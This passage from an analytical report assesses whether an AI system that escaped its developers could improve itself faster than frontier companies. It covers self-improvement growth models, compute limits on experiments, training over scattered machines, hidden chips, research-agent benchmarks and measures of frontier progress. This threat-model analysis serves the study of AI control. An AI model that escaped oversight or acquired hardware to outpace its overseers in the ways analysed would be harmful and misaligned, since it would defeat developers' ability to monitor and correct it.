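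Patel doubted that AIs could make this much progress without human experts. He pointed out that companies spend billions of dollars on examples and exercises that capture expert judgement, and argued that these are partly why models got so good at programming. Greenblatt thought that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power, and that the exercises have improved mainly because developers now know which ones to build. Models also do much of the work of building the exercises.

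Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5 per cent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a good answer to the argument about spending, but not to the claim that AIs can write the exercises themselves. If Patel is right about expert data, an escaped system would be worse off than a company, because the system couldn't easily hire thousands of specialists.

Patel also asked why progress hadn't been faster already, if good ideas matter so much. Many researchers tried to get models to reason in 2022, but success came only after companies had far more computing power. Greenblatt agreed that computing power helps researchers succeed despite mistakes, but thought that many more researchers with excellent judgement would also have sped things up. Greenblatt's speed-up depends on two separate factors, the returns to thinking and how far experiments limit research.

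Greenblatt and Patel disagreed mainly about whether skills learned on small, measurable tasks would transfer to other work. Developers can train a model on AI research by giving it such tasks, such as getting a small model to a set level of performance in less time. Greenblatt expects models trained on many of these tasks to become good at research generally, and at learning unfamiliar work quickly. For example, he thinks a current model can understand a large body of computer code in an hour about as well as a person would after a few weeks, whereas models from around 2024 could match only about a day of human study. Patel doubted that success on measurable tasks would carry over to running a company or persuading a president, because developers can't turn those into short exercises with clear scores.

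Greenblatt replied that AIs could transform the world through research and engineering alone, even if they were poor at politics. Patel partly conceded, writing afterwards that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up is plausible. How much Patel's doubt matters here depends on what counts as overtaking. An escaped system could pull ahead in research output without becoming good at politics or business, but if overtaking means doing better at every kind of work, poor transfer to other skills could keep the system behind even after a very large gain in research.

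### Why growth comes in steps

In the accelerating case with a first doubling of six months, the infinitely many doubling times add up to about 46 months. Software efficiency in the equation therefore becomes infinite at that point, and on a graph the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Most expect the equation to stop matching reality before then.

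In an August 2026 paper, Ord gives one reason why capability couldn't become infinite. In the equation, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a system benefits from an improvement only after finishing it and starting to use it. If each round of improvement takes at least an hour, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, though the total could still be enormous.

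Ord proves that growth in steps reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold. The total time taken by infinitely many generations must be finite, and capability must rise without limit over those generations. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition, because they add up to one year. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to meet it, so their total grows without limit.

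Whether capability reaches an asymptote depends much more on how quickly generation times shrink than on the size of each gain. A system that became a trillion times more capable every week would never reach one, because its generation time would stay at one week, but gains of a single point per generation would be enough if generation times shrank fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, the endless series of doublings would take four years in total.

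Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and Ord considers this much more likely. Suppose capability grows at a rate of 10 per cent a month after one month, 20 per cent after two, 30 per cent after three, and so on. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of *e*<sup>0.05*t*²</sup>, which is more than 1,300 after a year but finite at every date. The growth equation can't describe this pattern, because any faster-than-exponential growth it produces reaches infinity in a finite time.

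Ord's correction therefore gives little reassurance about the first few years, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. But the correction does rule out using the date of the asymptote as a forecast. In the worked case, the equation must have failed by 46 months, and that figure doesn't show when a system would reach any particular level of ability.

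### Which loops are short

Ord gives rough generation times for harnesses, pretraining and new chip-making technology. The other two in the table are judgements.

| Improvement | Rough generation time |
|---|---|
| Harness | Seconds to hours |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to weeks |
| Pretraining a successor | Months |
| New chip design for existing factories | Years |
| New chip-making technology | Decades |

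The short loops are the easiest for an escaped system to use, but they probably run out of improvements first, and repeating them more often doesn't help once there is little left to improve. Ord expects that an agent repeatedly redesigning its own harness would make some gains and then stall, because the model inside stays the same.

Suppose the best possible harness makes a system twice as productive, and the system finds it within a month. If pretraining a new model takes six months and doubles productivity again, the system is four times as productive after six months, and eight times after it has adapted its harness to the new model. After that, how fast it improves depends on how often it can finish a new model. If it can't pretrain a new model, it stays near the level it reached in the first month, apart from what it gains by fine-tuning.

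An estimate should therefore use the generation time of the slowest loop that the system needs and that still has room for improvement. Doubling time isn't a substitute, because it doesn't show how often the system can use what it has learned. A loop that doubles capability every week has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two weeks, but the second gives the system half as many chances to do so.

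Generation times can also shrink for a while and then stop. Suppose one turn of the loop takes 13 weeks at first, each turn is 10 per cent shorter than the last, and no turn can take less than a week. Suppose each turn also makes the system 10 per cent more capable. The loop reaches the one-week minimum after about 24 turns, or a little over two years, when the system is about ten times as capable as at the start. After that, growth is exponential, with a doubling about every seven weeks. Capability grows about 140-fold in the following year, if the system doesn't run out of improvements.

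Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to follow roughly this path: growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AIs take over the research and generation times fall, continues at a fast but steady rate, and levels off as the system approaches some limit. The limit could come from the hardware, the type of algorithm, the training data or the weaknesses of the AI that started the process, so it could be far below the highest intelligence possible.

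*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that the length of the development cycle limits progress once research labour is plentiful, and that rising difficulty can later end the acceleration. In its model, organisations that share their improvements can accelerate as a group even when none could alone. An escaped system could benefit from published research in the same way, so it might keep improving quickly with returns below 1 as long as it had access to other people's new discoveries.

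## Allowing for experiments, training runs and human judgement

The growth equation treats AI research as pure thinking, but most ideas for improving a model fail, and researchers usually find out by training one. An escaped system has few chips to spare for such experiments. Tadepalli's estimate of a 49 per cent chance of lasting acceleration leaves out this constraint. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calls limited computing power the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

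### How far thinking can replace experiments

Researchers can sometimes make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, for example by designing one careful small experiment in place of ten crude large ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well this works. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however much thinking there is. At 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, just as a firm whose ten taxis all have drivers gains nothing from an eleventh driver.

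The table shows how much total research effort grows if the number of AI researchers rises while the computing power for experiments stays the same. The two inputs have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 30 | 270 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
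| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a setting like the third row, in which unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That would still let a company make a decade of progress in four months. The same multiple would give an escaped system much less progress, because its few chips would make its starting pace much slower.

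*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and the companies gave each researcher far more computing power, as they would if one could easily replace the other. At the estimated elasticity of 2.58, plentiful AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

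Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research depends on how many experiments close to frontier size a company can run. These experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because frontier models grew so quickly. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the taxi case.

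So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are rough. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much as its final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results would be distorted. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but one check, which prices chips differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it from above 1 to below 1.

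Which version fits an escaped system depends on what it is trying to build. The first is closer if it wants a faster way to run its existing model, since it can test one in minutes. A new base model (the model that comes out of pretraining, before any fine-tuning) that beats the frontier probably needs tests at near frontier size, so the second version is closer for that.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI work through the case in between, an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power, so extra researchers alone count for a third as much as extra researchers and chips together. This divides the returns to software research by three and brings all their estimates of those returns below 1. If returns were 1 and software efficiency took six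 months to double the first time, the same correction would cut the three-year gain from 64-fold to about 15-fold.

That correction may be too large. If better software halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind, and no correction is needed. The correction still applies if each experiment has to match the largest model the system could build, because that model uses all the available chips however efficient the software is. For an escaped system, I would therefore lower the central estimate of returns from 1 to between a third and 1, which makes a slowdown more likely than an acceleration.

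Ho and Whitfill expect to learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis, and they suggest several. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover. Other experiments could check whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, or measure how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. They doubt that this would resolve everything, partly because a test at frontier scale needs a frontier-sized budget. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply, by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

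### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. Earlier research had estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with individual improvements removed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the improvements they tested less than doubled efficiency. Combined, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

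They then trained models of increasing size using the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. If the trend holds, all the methods they considered give a total gain of about 3,360-fold for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶.

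The larger figure comes from a long extrapolation, because the biggest model in these experiments had 29 million weights. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out fine-tuning and the training that teaches models to reason at length. The growing advantage of transformers is better established than its exact size in a large run.

A small operator can still use large-scale methods that others have already found. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, an escaped system with 200 research chips could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations in about two days. Finding the next such method would be harder, because it might perform no better than the old one in a small test, or even worse. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

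If a frontier run takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and researchers can trust experiments a thousandth of that size, each experiment would take 17 days on the escaped system's 200 chips, so it could run 21 a year. OpenAI's 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025 could have run about 90,000 a year. If reliable results needed experiments a hundredth the size of a frontier run, the escaped system could run two a year.

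Cunningham and colleagues give a reason not to project the past pattern onto a system with fixed hardware. Companies have added chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that get the most out of a small run. A system that couldn't get more chips would look for different methods.

The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that such a search can find large gains. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. According to METR (2026), they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Muon, a method for adjusting weights that a contestant invented for the speedrun, has since spread widely, so some small-scale discoveries are useful elsewhere. But most of the early gains came from research done outside the contest.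 Later gains came more slowly, with each 1 per cent taking roughly 16 hours of skilled work.

### Training on scattered machines

An outside system might try to get around its hardware limit by training across many scattered machines. In an ordinary training run, chips exchange updates after every step, using connections far faster than the internet. Sending a trillion one-byte weights once over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Training over the internet therefore relies on methods that exchange less data or exchange it less often.

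These methods work for fairly small models. Pluralis, a company that develops them, trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that even the largest training runs over the internet use about 1,000 times less computing power than centralised training. The biggest model it lists has 40 billion weights.

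Better methods could narrow that gap. Google DeepMind (2026) described a system that trains across separate sites at internet-scale bandwidth, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods of synchronising them, and can combine older and newer chips in one run. This mainly helps an organisation that already owns several data centres. A frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would still take about 35,000 H100s running without interruption, or many more ordinary graphics cards. For now, an estimate should allow for small models trained on scattered machines, but not for a frontier-sized successor.

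### What research agents achieve on small budgets

Several projects have let AI agents improve AI software with little human help. They differ in what the agents could change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrote its own harness. It kept an archive of earlier versions, altered them and tested the results on programming problems. Its score on a standard software engineering benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent without any change to the underlying model's weights.

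PostTrainBench tests fine-tuning by giving an agent ten hours on one H100 to turn a small base model into a useful assistant. In early 2026 the best agent averaged about 23 per cent across the benchmark's tests, against 51 per cent for the developers' own fine-tuned versions of the same models. But on the narrow skill of calling software tools, one agent scored 89 per cent, against 67 per cent for the developer's version.

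Other agents worked on pretraining itself. Whitfill and Wu note that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent from 2025, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. That saves a large company a lot of money, but halving the training time would take about 70 such gains. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left an agent to experiment on a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 changes took about 11 per cent off the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

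METR's speedrun experiment shows most clearly what happens as the budget grows, because it started from a program that people had already spent almost two years improving. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000, five days and 32 H100s. It then reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance. The apparent gains from the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

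METR estimates that each 1 per cent takes $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person up to a budget of about $3,300. This break-even point is very uncertain. It drops to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. METR attributes this partly to an inefficient harness, but expects that a better one would save money without finding much more. The agents quickly found the kinds of improvement they were good at, mostly small adjustments to settings, and then slowed down. An escaped system with 200 research chips could repeat the whole experiment more than 400 times a year, but the total gain would be less than 400 times as large, because a second run would probably find many of the same improvements.

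These results probably understate what agents can do now. METR (2026) counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents as of April, so the agents in the experiment started from a program that other agents had already worked on. OpenAI has since released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the experiment with current models would show whether the slowdown comes from the task or the agents.

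None of these projects produced a better frontier base model, and the smaller gains eventually run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program already running at half the hardware's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. Any part of the process that doesn't improve can also limit the overall gain. If two steps each use half the computation and the AI can improve only one, the total only halves even if the AI eliminates all the computation in that step.

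### Whether research still needs human judgement

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford University, told Schlak in June 2026 that such AI still needed people to choose which part of the code it should work on, because it couldn't break a goal like "develop a superintelligence" into useful tasks. It also needed people to check the results. Yang considers verification the main gap, since a system that can't check whether its latest change is an improvement may get stuck after one round of self-improvement.

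Suppose a system tries 1,000 changes, of which 20 help, and its test wrongly passes 5 per cent of the useless ones. It will accept the 20 good changes along with 49 useless ones, so about 70 per cent of the changes it accepts will be useless. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made this mistake in METR's experiment. Repeating the test on the 69 accepted changes would remove nearly all the useless ones, and this is easy if each test takes two minutes. If each test takes 17 days, the system needs good judgement about which changes to test at all. Poor judgement therefore holds the system back more when chips are scarce.

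Retesting doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing. Some of the agents' speedrun gains came from tricks tuned so closely to the contest's target that they would have little use elsewhere. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models, but only 50 to 60 per cent of the measured gain, and an escaped system would have no maintainer to reject the rest.

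Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a broader objection, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that AI is already superhuman in some areas, such as research mathematics, and expects more to follow. But he thinks models remain weak in intuition and creativity, and that forecasters underrate how much people still slow the building of models and the division of resources within a company. He adds that efficiency gains haven't yet produced much smaller and cheaper models, as an intelligence explosion would require.

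Part of this objection doesn't apply to an escaped system, which has no committees competing over chips. The part about intuition applies more strongly, because the system has no experienced colleagues to ask.

Recent progress has weakened the claim that models lack research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic of decisions that people and models made during AI research. The company's 2025 models beat the human researchers 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is evidence about choosing a good next step in a project that people set up, but weaker evidence about choosing the project itself, which was Yang's other concern.

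Researchers disagreed about how much was missing. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Eleven brought up limits on computing power and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to Yang's view.

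Each camp had an explanation for the other's view. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some interviewees noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. The sample is no guide to how common each view is, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part and the selection wasn't random. The interviews also predate the 2026 results. They are more useful as a list of possible obstacles, of which limited computing power is the one that better models do least to remove.

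### Which improvements to count

An estimator should count an improvement only if the system could both make it and test it on its own hardware within the forecast period. The table applies this rule to a frontier-sized model. Improvements in the middle column should count for less because the system could make them but would struggle to test them well.

| Setting | Count | Count at a discount | Leave out |
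|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, with the model still running on the developer's chips | Better harness | None | Anything that needs the weights |
| 16 outside chips | Better harness, faster inference | Light fine-tuning on a narrow skill | Long further training, new base model |
| 1,000 outside chips | Better harness, faster inference, narrow fine-tuning | Long further training, small new models | Frontier-sized base model |
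| Scattered personal computers | Better harness | Small new models | Frontier-sized base model |
| 2,500 hidden chips at the developer | Better harness, faster inference, narrow fine-tuning | Long further training, methods copied from the company's research | Frontier-sized base model of its own |

The last column depends on how many years the forecast covers. At the training speed assumed above, one frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take almost four years on 2,500 chips and more than nine years on 1,000. A ten-year forecast could include such a run, but the resulting model would be the size of those companies were already building when the run began.

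The estimator should also separate gains in output from gains in ability. Suppose a system on 1,000 outside chips doubles its productivity with a better harness and makes inference four times as efficient. It can then do eight times as much work, but its best model is no more capable than when it escaped, apart from what the harness adds.

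## Measuring how fast the frontier is moving

An escaped system can overtake the frontier only by improving faster than the companies do for long enough to close the gap. The most convenient unit for comparing the two rates is doublings of software efficiency per year, because the growth equation already uses it. Companies don't publish that figure, so outsiders infer it from how well models predict text, how long a task they can complete, how they score on benchmarks and how many chips their developers have. In late 2026 these measures gave conflicting evidence about whether progress had recently sped up.

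### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

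In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

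*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these figures, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

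The factor of seven is large partly because progress was slow in the earlier period. The drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of decline at 0.022 a year. After GPT-4, the loss hardly fell. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was little better on this measure.

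That pattern may have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fall in 2026 came from that backlog, and the pace should drop when the backlog runs out. The faster period has lasted less than a year, which is too short to tell whether this explanation is right. The new pace can't last indefinitely, because a loss of 0.76 falling by 0.156 a year would reach zero within five years, and a loss of zero would require a model to predict every fragment of a text with certainty, which is impossible.

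Another worry is that developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the loss might have fallen faster on OpenAI's sample, which consists of code, than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the choice made little difference to the results. This suggests that using code isn't a problem in general, but OpenAI's sample could still be unusual, and the company admits it is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into fragments.

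The measure's largest gap is that it ignores everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. In Ivanov's set of open-weight models, scores rose by 6.9 points a year even when the loss stayed the same, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall.

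Loss is also hard to convert into doublings of efficiency, because the conversion depends on the floor, the loss that would remain however good the model was, and nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Suppose each doubling of effective computing power (hardware multiplied by software efficiency) removes 10 per cent of the loss above the floor. At the 2026 pace, loss falls from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months. That fall takes 2.1 doublings (3.3 a year) if the floor is 0.3, and 3.8 doublings (6 a year) if it is 0.5. A company whose hardware grows fourfold a year gets two doublings a year from hardware, so software would account for the other 1.3 to 4.

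### Length of tasks

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than loss because it is measured in human working time. But multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model whose horizon is moving through the 2-to-30-minute range will seem to be accelerating.

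The measure is also running out of tasks that are hard enough for the best models. METR reported in early 2026 that these models could do almost all of its expanded set. The full title of its November update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's *Notes* (2026) describe a test in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed a well-known benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at a success rate of 80 per cent, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. A model credited with 33-hour tasks on benchmarks would thus manage one-hour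 tasks in OpenAI's own work.

A constant ratio would change the estimated level of ability but not its growth rate. More importantly here, Naam finds that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, task length on benchmarks overstates how fast the frontier is moving in the work that matters most for this question.

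### Benchmark indices

Epoch AI's capability index depends less on any one set of tasks. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Ivanov cites a higher Epoch AI figure for the frontier, 16.6 points a year.

Whether that counts as a general acceleration depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up two- to threefold on three of four measures, but found no speedup on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning on other settings. An index will tend to rise faster if it is built from tasks that companies train for.

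The indices don't show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss record. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. If so, a base model could improve suddenly while its final score stayed on trend. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

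Anthropic's models seem to have sped up. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the trend for Anthropic models on METR's index, including unreleased ones, is 29 points a year. One possible explanation is that AI has begun to accelerate the company's research. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist suggests instead that each company's progress sped up once, by about a factor of two, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, it would be wrong to multiply the two jumps together or to treat either as a reason to expect a third. The data on individual companies are too sparse to rule out either explanation.

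### Growth in hardware and software

Growth in AI chips is easier to measure than growth in AI ability. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Its *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) finds that the capacity to run AI agents on all the chips sold so far has grown faster, and projects that this growth will slow. A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the market's, as OpenAI's did in 2025, when it rose about fourfold.

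These figures describe what companies could do with their chips, but many of those chips serve customers. The figures matter for an escaped system mainly because its own hardware may not grow. A system with 1,000 chips would have had 1/1,700 as many as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's total grows fourfold in a year, the same 1,000 chips would equal 1/7,000 of it.

Estimates of software progress alone are rarer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at how quickly the price of a given level of performance has fallen among open models, and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. The remaining gain is about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. The Forethought estimate is a doubling every six months, or two a year.

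Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, get a lower figure by experiment. They trained small models using different combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or about 0.9 doublings a year. This estimate covers only pretraining and public methods, so the companies' own rate is probably higher.

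Small experiments also miss methods that mostly help large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. This method would give a company two doublings of efficiency, but would give a system that could do only the small run about a seventh of a doubling. A rate measured at frontier scale therefore shouldn't be applied to an escaped system, even one that reads every paper the companies publish.

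### Who is doing the companies' research

People are doing a shrinking share of the work of building the best "human-built" models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from the company's October securities filing, which also reports that daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

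The amount of code written is a poor measure of research productivity, because when code becomes easier to write, people write more of it and the extra code is worth less. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase means individual researchers are a little more than twice as productive.

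The 26 per cent figure is closer to what an estimator needs, but it doesn't translate directly into speed either. If Claude did its 26 per cent in no time and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The figure would also be inflated if the model doing the rating overrated its own contribution, and that error might grow as models change.

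OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives less direct evidence. It reports that the share of research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. OpenAI warns that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. The company also tests models on tasks taken from its own AI research, such as debugging experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on these, against 41.7 for GPT-5.5, released less than three months earlier.

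The contest is therefore increasingly between supervised and unsupervised AI research. A copy of Claude outside Anthropic gains no advantage by being an AI, since the company runs many more copies of the same model or a better one. The escaped copy avoids approvals and monitoring, but it loses the people who would notice when a line of research has gone wrong. Even if supervision reduced a company's research output by 30 per cent, a company with 350 times as many research chips as the escaped copy would still have the equivalent of 245 times as many.

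### What could slow the companies down

Safety requirements have begun to delay models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI also paused a training run after July 2026, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing releases.

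Halting a training run delays the next model, but shelving a release doesn't move the frontier back, because the frontier includes unreleased models. The company that shelved GPT-6.1 Astra still has it, and researchers there may still be able to use what they learned from it. The delay was short even for the public, who got GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Pachocki has proposed a broader approach, in which companies would agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They call slowing down urgent and think this version would help, though less than other proposals. One of their worries is that developers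 could game the limit, for example with a model that never wrote the letter Z, which would have a terrible loss but could still be extremely capable.

Even if companies followed it honestly, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, assuming Ivanov's results carry over to the companies' best models, which Ivanov calls far from given. Anthropic expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, and to use the time to find better ways of training. If software efficiency doubles twice a year, companies that stop all research for six months lose one doubling. If they stop only large training runs, most of the new methods will be ready when the runs resume, and the companies will soon recover much of the lost ground.

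An escaped system wouldn't be bound by any of this. It could also use whatever the companies went on publishing during a pause.

### What could speed them up

AI systems now help with the research behind new models, which makes "human-built" inexact and could also make the frontier move faster than it has in the past. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, as one already has in mathematics.

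The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI development, goes further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast is only as reliable as measurements like those above.

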